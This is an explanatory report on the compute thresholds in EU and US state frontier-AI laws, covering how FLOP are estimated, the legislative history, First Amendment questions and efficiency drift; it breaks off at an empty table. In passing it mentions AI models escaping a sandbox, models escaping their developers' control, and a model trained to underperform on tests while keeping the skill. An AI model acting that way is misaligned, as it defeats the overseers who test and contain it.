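# Training-compute thresholds in frontier AI laws and the efficient models they miss

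## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law, that determines whether the law applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) model or to the company that trained it. Developers that use more than this amount to train a model take on legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting dangerous incidents, that developers below it usually don't have. The European Union (EU), California, New York and Illinois all use compute thresholds in their laws on frontier AI, a loose term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The threshold is 10^26 operations in the three states and 10^25, a tenth as many, in the EU.

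Legislators use the number of operations as a stand-in for what a model can do and what harm might follow, because computation is easier to measure than either. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call it the best available proxy before a model's release, but they also note that better algorithms keep producing more capable models with less computation. A developer can therefore train a strong model and stay under the threshold. Anyone who drafts or judges a scope clause, the part of a law that sets out which models and companies it covers, has to decide how much of that to tolerate.

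### What the number counts

A language model consists largely of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Training sets their values. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it.

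Pretraining, the first and traditionally longest stage, trains the model on a very large and broad body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on a smaller and more selective set of examples. Most also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and further training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, in all of these stages. A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication.

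A similar abbreviation, FLOPS, usually means operations per second, which is a speed. The two are easy to confuse, and a legal text may need both, as did SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law. The copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines a "computing cluster" partly by a speed, 10^20 operations per second, and a covered model partly by a total, 10^26 operations. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to reach the total.

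### Estimating training compute

Nobody has to count operations one by one. For pretraining, the standard estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The six comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass the model computes its prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many.

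Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

C = 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is just over the European threshold and about an eighth of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach the American threshold, its developer could train a model of the same size on about 167 trillion tokens, or use the same amount of text to train a model with about 833 billion parameters.

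A smaller model can therefore take more compute to train than a larger one. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to several unnamed small models. One has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The first model took about 70% more compute, though it has less than a sixth of the parameters.

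The word "active" matters especially for large models. In a dense model, every parameter helps process every token. Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which routes each token through a few of many sub-networks and leaves the rest idle. Idle parameters add almost no operations. If the invented model had a trillion parameters in all, with 100 billion active for any one token, its training compute would still be about 1.2 × 10^25. Putting the full trillion into the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above the American threshold. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but only for "some dense" language models, where total and active are the same. Its more general rule (the number of passes times the operations in each pass) works for both designs.

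Reinforcement learning needs a further term because the model first has to generate the attempts it learns from. Generating text takes only forward passes, which use about two operations per active parameter per token. If the invented model generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts and then trained on all of them, generation would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP and training would add 6 × 10^24. The total would rise from 1.2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25.

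A developer can also work out training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved in practice. The Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Running at half that speed, ten thousand of these chips would finish pretraining the invented model in about 28 days and would reach 10^26 operations in about 234 days.

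The Commission accepts any estimation method, provided that the developer documents its assumptions and the estimate is, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the true figure for an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 could be anywhere from 0.84 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold. The three state statutes do not specify a method or a margin of error.

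There is also the question of which computation belongs in the total. The states' definitions count the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. EU law speaks of a cumulative amount, and the Commission reads this as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety testing does not count, and neither does exploratory research that contributes only through what the staff learned from it. The state texts are silent on both synthetic data and research experiments. (Models built from other models raise harder counting problems, on which the laws also differ.)

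### The clauses in force or about to apply

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the EU text as of July 27, 2026, after the amending package known as the Digital Omnibus, which left the 10^25 figure in place. New York and Illinois modeled their laws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's definitions are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois passed its version as SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

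| Law | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Heavier tier | Applies from | Wording from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" greater than 10^25 floating point operations | Presumption of "high impact capabilities", which make a model one "with systemic risk" | None by company size | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | AI Act Service Desk |
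| California SB 53 | Training that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | The model is a "frontier model" and whoever trains it a "frontier developer" | "Large frontier developer": over $500 million in annual gross revenues, affiliates included | January 1, 2026 | California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same words as California | Same as California | Same as California | January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate |
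| Illinois SB 315 | Same words as California | Same as California | Same as California | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |

The EU's compute threshold creates a presumption, while the thresholds in the three American states are part of the legal definition. The EU classifies a model by whether it has high-impact capabilities, which Erben and colleagues explain as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them, but the provider can argue against the classification to the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In the three states, a developer cannot exempt a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations by showing that it turned out weak, nor can the state extend the law to one trained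 with 5 × 10^25 because it turned out strong.

The American definition also requires a frontier model to be a "foundation model", which all three states define as one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system built only to forecast the weather would not qualify, however much compute its training used. The states count "integer or floating-point" operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by doing its arithmetic in whole numbers. Article 51 mentions only floating-point operations.

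The three states' definitions also differ on when someone becomes a frontier developer. In California and New York, the term covers someone who has trained a frontier model, or has "initiated the training" of one, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training, months before its running total passes the threshold. Illinois omits the words about intention. Its definition covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A lawyer could argue that nobody in Illinois is a frontier developer until the total has been reached. The argument is weak because it would give "initiates" almost no effect, but California's wording avoids it altogether.

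According to the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or runs it at least partly within the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

### Duties on the model and duties on the developer

A company becomes a frontier developer under state law once it has trained one model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties concern "frontier models", and each new model counts as one only if its own training compute exceeds that threshold.

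In California, any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basics such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also notify the state within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models, such as a loss of control that injures someone. New York and Illinois require notice within 72 hours.

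Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. All three states define catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using frontier models internally. In all three states, the general civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation, apply only to large developers.

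Some duties apply to the company itself. New York and Illinois require a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement naming its main owners and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. In both states, the clauses that punish a failure to file refer to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", but neither state defines that term, a mistake later drafters should avoid.

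Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations last year and now releases a separate, more efficient one trained with 6 × 10^25. The company is a large frontier developer and must keep its framework for the older model. For the new model, California requires neither a transparency report nor a published risk assessment. If the new model causes a serious incident, the California Legislature encourages the company to report it but does not require it to. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk may not cover statements about the new model either, because the definition of that risk refers only to frontier models.

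California's whistleblower rules are the exception. They protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents who disclose that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The legislature wrote a second definition of catastrophic risk for this chapter alone, replacing "frontier model" with "foundation model". An employee of the invented company could therefore report such a danger from the new model and be protected. Illinois copied the whistleblower rules but kept a single definition, tied to frontier models, so its protection for warnings about dangerous activities covers only models above the compute threshold. New York's amended Act has no whistleblower section.

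The same release would be treated differently in Europe. The new model's 6 × 10^25 FLOP is well above the EU threshold of 10^25, so its provider would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply to each model above the threshold, regardless of what else the company has trained. Providers of general-purpose models below the threshold still have lighter duties under the Act. The Commission uses a second, much lower compute figure as one indication that a model is general-purpose. To set it, the Commission looked at models with around a billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

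### Where the 10^26 figure came from

The US compute threshold began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists it as a threshold regime no longer in effect.

By then California's legislature had already used the same figure in a much stricter bill, SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, measured at average cloud prices when training began. A separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million applied to fine-tuning a covered model. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute figures. Before training a covered model, developers would have needed a safety protocol and the means to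 shut the model down fully. They also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The cost condition could have left some models trained with more than 10^26 operations outside the bill. Under the Commission's assumptions about H100 chips, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours, so it would cost less than $100 million if chips rented for less than about $1.80 per hour.

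SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, kept the 10^26 figure and dropped the cost condition. SB 1047 would have used the figure to trigger controls on training and release that came close to a release ban. SB 53 replaced those controls with mostly disclosure duties, so the figure is again used roughly as it was at first, to decide who files a report.

New York adopted the same definitions as California, but only after amending its law. The original bill, as the New York State Senate printed it, paired 10^26 operations with a $100 million compute cost. It also covered models trained by distillation, which transfers knowledge from a frontier model. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for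 Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the cost condition and the distillation clause. It also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Illinois adopted the same definitions in July 2026.

Congress has not enacted a counterpart. The three main federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, had not become law as of December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026).

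## Why drafters choose compute over capability or content

The EU and the three states decide which AI models to regulate by counting the operations used to train them. They could have written laws based on capability instead, covering, for example, every model able to help someone build a biological weapon. Published defenses of their choice mostly give practical reasons. In the United States, a law based on a count of operations may also be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge, because the count doesn't depend on what a model says.

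### The practical case

Heim and Koessler (2024) list six advantages of training compute as a regulatory metric in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. The Institute for Law and AI gives a very similar list in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

For a drafter, timing may be the most useful of these advantages. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations the run will need, because it has already chosen the model's size and the amount of data and has budgeted for the chips. A law can therefore impose duties that apply from the start of training, such as protecting the model's weights from theft. A capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, can't be done until there is a model to test. A company that learns only then that a law covers it can no longer take precautions during training.

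Compute is also fairly easy to measure and check. Cloud companies already bill by chip-hours, as the Institute for Law and AI points out, so a regulator could compare a developer's figure with those records without seeing the model's design or training data. Capability evaluations have no comparable standard. Developers and researchers use competing tests for the same skill, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the score. It is particularly hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a tester who fails to get dangerous instructions out of it may have used poor prompts.

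Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is difficult to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying skill, but to lower the operation count it has to train less, which produces a weaker model unless its methods improve. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but they regard this as natural progress rather than circumvention. That fairly describes the developer's motives, but it makes little difference to someone deciding what a law should cover, since the model ends up below the threshold either way.

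The case for compute as a sign of risk rests on scaling laws, which researchers have observed across many training runs. As developers use more compute, a model's prediction error falls in a fairly regular way. Models with lower error tend to be better at practical tasks, which means they can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. Each of these relationships is only approximate. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and larger models have done worse on a few tasks. How much harm follows from an ability depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk".

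Specialized models show how crude a measure compute can be. The Institute for Law and AI describes MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When researchers had it look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, some of them known chemical agents. Executive Order 14110 tried to cover specialized biology models with a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The state laws have no such threshold.

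Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares developers with small budgets. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million, assuming an H100 chip rents for $1.80 per hour, a price they call rather optimistic. At the same rent, the Commission's assumptions about chip speed would put the larger run at about $100 million. Few startups or university laboratories could afford the larger run at either price. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise cites the lack of burden on smaller training runs as a key advantage.

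This protection weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite research in which the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubled about every 2.1 years. If that continued, a $70 million run would cost about $7 million seven years later. A fixed threshold can therefore start to cover smaller companies that the legislature meant to leave alone, even as better algorithms let more capable models stay below it.

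### A filter and not the measure of risk

Heim and Koessler propose using compute as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments, not compute, would then determine what precautions the developer must take. Heim and Koessler compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which the agency first checks whether a contaminant has passed a certain concentration and only then does more thorough work. The Institute for Law and AI likewise calls a compute threshold a trigger for scrutiny, not an end in itself.

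They also suggest that the cruder a metric is, the less costly and less final the duties attached to it should be. By this standard, California's SB 53 makes better use of the 10^26 figure than SB 1047 would have. Requiring a company to publish information about a model that turns out to be harmless wastes some time and money, but blocking the model's release would cost much more.

A compute threshold used as a filter can wrongly include a weak model or wrongly exclude a strong one, and the law can correct only the first error. Later evaluations can show that the weak model is harmless, and the law can then relax the developer's duties. But the law never requires an evaluation of the excluded model that might reveal the mistake.

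Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's framework must explain how the company defines and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This is close to the second stage that Heim and Koessler recommend, although the company sets the thresholds, not the regulator. But the framework has to cover only models above the compute threshold, so the law doesn't require this better test of risk for an efficient model that falls below it.

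### Content-based and content-neutral laws

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits the government from abridging freedom of speech. When someone challenges a law under it, a court often first decides whether the law is content-based or content-neutral, because this determines how hard the law is to defend.

The leading case is *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), about a town that applied different rules to outdoor signs depending on the kind of information they carried. Under *Reed*, a law is content-based if it applies to speech "because of the topic discussed or the idea or message expressed". Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, presuming them unconstitutional unless the government proves that they are narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A content-neutral law gets intermediate scrutiny, so it must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech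 without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

As the Supreme Court explained in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), courts treat even a neutrally worded law as content-based if the government can't justify it without referring to the content of the speech, or if the government adopted it because it disagreed with the message.

*City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) made the test somewhat easier for governments to meet. Austin banned new signs advertising things located elsewhere but was more lenient with signs about things on the same premises, so an official had to read a sign to know which rule applied. Haynes Boone's *Sign Ordinances and the First Amendment* explains that the majority still found the rule neutral on its face, because officials read the signs only to draw "neutral, location-based lines". According to FindLaw's summary, the Court compared this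 to rules on solicitation, where someone has to read or hear the words to know whether the speaker is asking for something.

The justices then sent the case back so that lower courts could consider whether the city had an improper purpose, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin LLC*. Three justices dissented. In the dissenting opinion, Justice Thomas argued that a law is content-based under *Reed* even if it sorts signs only by their function, such as advertising or directing people elsewhere.

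In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court upheld a law that made it illegal to distribute or maintain the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company gave up control. The Court treated the law as content-neutral. TikTok could not "avoid or mitigate" the law's effects by changing what appeared on the app, and one of the government's reasons, keeping data on 170 million users away from China, had nothing to do with what those users said. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow. The appeals court had upheld the same law after assuming that strict scrutiny applied, so a content-based law can survive, but it is much harder for the government to defend.

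### Applying the tests to a scope clause

Training or releasing a model may not count as speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text people produce with it, but probably not the model's weights. It relies mainly on a 1990s dispute over an encryption program, in which a district court sided with a programmer who argued that publishing his code was academic expression. The litigation left no binding precedent, and courts have since considered how functional a piece of software is. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court said that it had no clear framework for laws that regulate something other than speech but burden people who speak, and it assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. If weights are not protected, drafters may not need a neutral scope clause to avoid a First Amendment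 problem.

If a court does apply the First Amendment, though, a threshold of 10^26 operations looks neutral on its face. A model trained on poetry reaches it the same way as one trained on chemistry papers, and nobody has to read either model's answers to find out whether it has. A developer can avoid the threshold only by using fewer operations, not by changing the model's answers.

The requirement that a frontier model also be a foundation model is a little less clearly content-neutral, because an official may have to examine the model's training data and outputs. This is probably acceptable after *City of Austin*, because the official would be checking for breadth rather than a particular subject. The lower threshold for biology models in Executive Order 14110 came closer to being content-based, since it depended on the subject of the training data.

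A law that covered any model able to explain how to make a nerve agent would look content-based for two reasons. To apply it, an official would have to question the model and decide whether its answers contained that explanation. A developer could also take its model outside the law by training it not to discuss the subject.

The state would reply that it is regulating a tool's dangerous function and not an idea. That might not be enough. In its TikTok opinion, the Supreme Court pointed to the federal ban on material support for terrorists as an example of a law that regulates speech by its function or purpose. The answer could also differ between capabilities. A model's ability to break into a computer network by itself looks more like conduct than like speech about a topic, so not every capability test would raise the problem to the same degree. (Singling out large companies can raise a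 separate speech problem.)

A law that uses a compute threshold can still be challenged as regulating content, because a court can look at the law's justification as well as its wording. In SB 53, "catastrophic risk" includes the risk that a frontier model will provide "expert-level assistance" in creating certain weapons. A challenger could argue that the state's real concern is the content of models' output. The definition also excludes information already publicly available in much the same form, so applying it may require comparing a model's answers with other publications.

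The state probably has the better argument. Its stated concern is deaths, injuries and property damage, and the same definition covers cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and models that escape their developers' control. But the dispute is about the purpose of the whole law, and a drafter can't settle that by putting a number in the scope clause.

### When the duty itself is to speak

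A scope clause decides which developers have duties. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish information. Even a developer selected by neutral criteria can object to that requirement, because compelling speech, like restricting it, can violate the First Amendment.

Governor Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) around the time he vetoed SB 1047. The report recommends much more public disclosure by AI companies, but warns that disclosure requirements may raise First Amendment concerns by compelling speech. It concludes from earlier cases that courts are more likely to uphold a requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" rather than "highly subjective", and if producing it is not "unduly burdensome".

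Some of SB 53's requirements fit that description easily, such as the duty to list the languages a model supports and the kinds of output it produces. Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are harder to classify, because two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it would materially help someone make a biological weapon. The law reduces the burden by letting companies assess risk under their own frameworks, put the required information in a document they already publish, and redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. But a risk assessment is still not a plain statement of fact, and a company could object to publishing one on the same grounds whether the law used a compute threshold or a capability test.

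A neutral scope clause is therefore of limited help to the duties states have enacted. It would matter more for a law that restricted training or release, because it would determine whose speech the government could restrict, if training or release counts as speech. Even there, other features of the law may matter more. Mark and Scher expect AI model licensing to survive a First Amendment challenge, largely because of its procedural safeguards for developers. They are much less confident about classifying AI research, since courts presume that direct bans on publication are unconstitutional.

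Using a compute threshold in a disclosure law removes one possible speech argument against it. If a law selected models by the dangerous subjects they can discuss and required their developers to publish risk assessments, a challenger could object on speech grounds to both the selection criterion and the publication requirement. With a compute threshold, the challenger could still object to the publication requirement.

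### The reasons on record

Drafters may have chosen compute partly to avoid these speech problems, but the reasons they and their advisers have published are practical. Heim and Koessler list six advantages of compute, and protection from a First Amendment challenge is not among them. The Institute for Law and AI also lists six and omits it, although its article first appeared in a law journal and discusses at length how courts might use compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) presents a threshold as attractive because it is "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Bommasani and colleagues discuss the First Amendment only in connection with disclosure, and their chapter on thresholds treats compute as a problem of measurement and policy.

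The best evidence of the California Legislature's reasons is in SB 53 itself. In finding (k), a statement of purpose at the start of the law, the legislature says it wants to learn about risks from "the very most advanced" systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must look at similar thresholds in federal law and international standards and consult outside groups. It must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether an outsider can verify the answer.

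Bommasani and colleagues had recommended almost the same tests three months earlier, under the names "determination time", "measurability" and "external verifiability". The legislature cites their working group in its findings, so it very likely took the tests from them. None of the findings mentions free speech.

In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026), Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, recalled working hard with the governor to make SB 53 a bill that would be meaningful "and that he would sign". The speech advantage seems to be a by-product of a choice that drafters made for other reasons.

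The drafters' practical reasons for choosing compute could have the side benefit of helping California defend its law in court. Courts may ask why a government adopted a law, and a record about measurement, timing and cost would serve California better than one full of complaints about what chatbots say. Other legislatures could benefit from writing their practical reasons into the findings, as California did. But California's record also contains several warnings that the threshold will miss dangerous models, and a challenger could quote them to argue that the law does little to advance the state's interest in safety.

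### The gap was foreseen

The best-known of these warnings came from Governor Newsom, who later signed SB 53. In his September 2024 *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models". He wrote that such a law could give the public "a false sense of security" because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

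Newsom gave no example of such a model and no estimate of how soon one might appear. He also objected that SB 1047 would have applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted legislators to consider whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, includes none of these criteria in its scope clause. It keeps the 10^26 figure, so his objection to the threshold applies to SB 53 as well, though less is at stake because a covered company mainly has to publish documents.

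The California Report (Bommasani and colleagues), which appeared between the veto and the new law, said that legislators should not use training compute alone and that, if they used it at all, it might work best as a first filter. It noted that rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency could require very frequent updates to the threshold, and that developers were starting to spend more compute on running models and relatively less on training them. It added that distillation and the use of large amounts of synthetic data made the total harder to count. The report also warned against ordinary measures of company size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build an influential and potentially risky model.

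A request for public comments on a draft drew more than 60 submissions. Commenters disagreed about whether compute thresholds were useful, but everyone who discussed the thresholds accepted that they had significant flaws.

Setting the threshold at 10^26 operations also carried a known risk of missing advanced models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models of the day between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. They described a threshold of 10^26 as aimed at models beyond the current frontier, with "some chance of being underinclusive". The EU's lower threshold also covered models at the frontier. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported that no known model had passed 10^26 as late as February 2025. The American threshold made most sense if developers kept using more compute to build more capable models. If they improved their models without using more compute,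 the law could keep missing those models.

The California Legislature acknowledged part of this risk in the statute itself. In finding (n), as AGORA reproduces it, the legislature says that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", could one day pose a serious risk of catastrophe, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

Finding (n) mentions smaller companies and models behind the frontier, but not a model that a large company trains below 10^26 operations and that performs as well as the best available. Such a model uses less compute but is still at the frontier in capability, which is where the legislature said in finding (k) that it wanted to look.

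## Testing the threshold against gains in algorithmic efficiency

As algorithms improve, a capability that once took more than 10^26 operations to train can fall below the American threshold without any change in the law. Drafters can estimate how fast this happens from published rates of improvement, but these rates differ widely, partly because researchers have measured different things.

### Calculating the drift

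Suppose that a capability takes C operations to reach today and that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, the number of operations needed for the same capability is

C / g^t

Researchers often give a halving time instead, which is how long the required compute takes to fall by half. For a halving time of h months, g is 2^(12/h), so a halving time of eight months means efficiency grows about 2.8-fold a year.

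President Biden's executive order introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. The best model a developer could have trained with exactly that many operations, using the methods of the day, marks the level of capability at which the order would have begun to apply, although nobody had trained such a model. If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, it halves four and a half times in three years, so by October 2026 a developer could reach that level with 10^26 / 2^4.5, or about 4.4 × 10^24 operations. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, the developer would need 10^26 / 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23. The first figure is less than half the European threshold of 10^25, and the second is less than a twentieth of it.

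California's SB 53 kept the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations, which in effect raised the level of capability at which the threshold applies. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, 23 months after the order. By then, 10^26 operations achieved about as much as 7 × 10^26 would have in October 2023 at the eight-month rate, or 3 × 10^27 at the sixfold rate.

Researchers call a total adjusted in this way "effective compute". Heim and Koessler consider it a "highly promising metric" for regulation, but a regulator would first have to choose a rate.

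### Where the rates come from

The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analyzed about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. For each one they recorded the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the publication date and how well the model predicted the next token in standard test texts. They then fitted the data to a version of this scaling law:

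L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other letters are constants, of which E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became.

Ho and colleagues replaced parameter count (N) and dataset size (D) with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage each year. A model from 2023 then counts as if it had more parameters and more data than an otherwise identical model from 2015. Because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the growth rates of the two effective values add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over three years, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26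 operations would fall to 3.9 × 10^23 at one end of that interval and 1.7 × 10^25 at the other. Only the second figure is above the European threshold of 10^25, so whether EU law presumes that such a model poses systemic risk could depend on where in the interval the true halving time lies.

Other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold from Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues based their estimate on the prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, so it may not closely reflect changes in training compute.

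The 2024 study covers only pretraining, so it misses improvements that developers make afterwards. As an example, writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o further to reason through problems. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, although o1-high also uses more compute on each answer.

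Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured finished models instead, which brings some of these later improvements into the estimate. They started with 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. No model had taken all the tests, so they assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This let them place every model on a single scale. They then related capability to training compute:

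capability = k × ln(compute) + b

In this equation, k is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k separately from b, they needed models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had enough data for three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year's rise increases capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

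The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from LLaMA 2 alone gives a gain of about fourfold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 alone gives about twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues cannot explain the difference. Their full range runs from onefold, which means no gain, to fiftyfold. At fiftyfold, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations would fall to 8 × 10^20 in three years. That is about 1% of the compute used in the smallest training run among the European Commission's examples, so a drafter can safely ignore the fiftyfold estimate. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

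### Why "catch-up" estimates are higher

Some analysts estimate how little compute anyone else needs to match a capability after one developer has reached it. They pick a benchmark score, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute as of each date, and fit a line through those models. For models released between 2023 and 2025, this method gives efficiency gains of roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how the analyst averages the results.

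Developers who are catching up have several advantages. They can train on the outputs of a stronger model, and the operations used to train that model don't appear in their own totals. They also know that the goal is achievable and often have some idea how the first developer achieved it. Sometimes the first model to reach a score used compute wastefully, which makes the score easy to match with less.

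Part of the measured gain may not be real, however. Developers learn to tune their models for well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training text, so the same score may mean less in 2025 than it did in 2023. Reasoning models also score higher partly because they use extra compute when answering. The method is also unstable, since its rates for individual score levels have ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some are based on only a handful of models.

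The table applies each rate to the same starting point, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Operations needed in October 2026 | Months for the requirement to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
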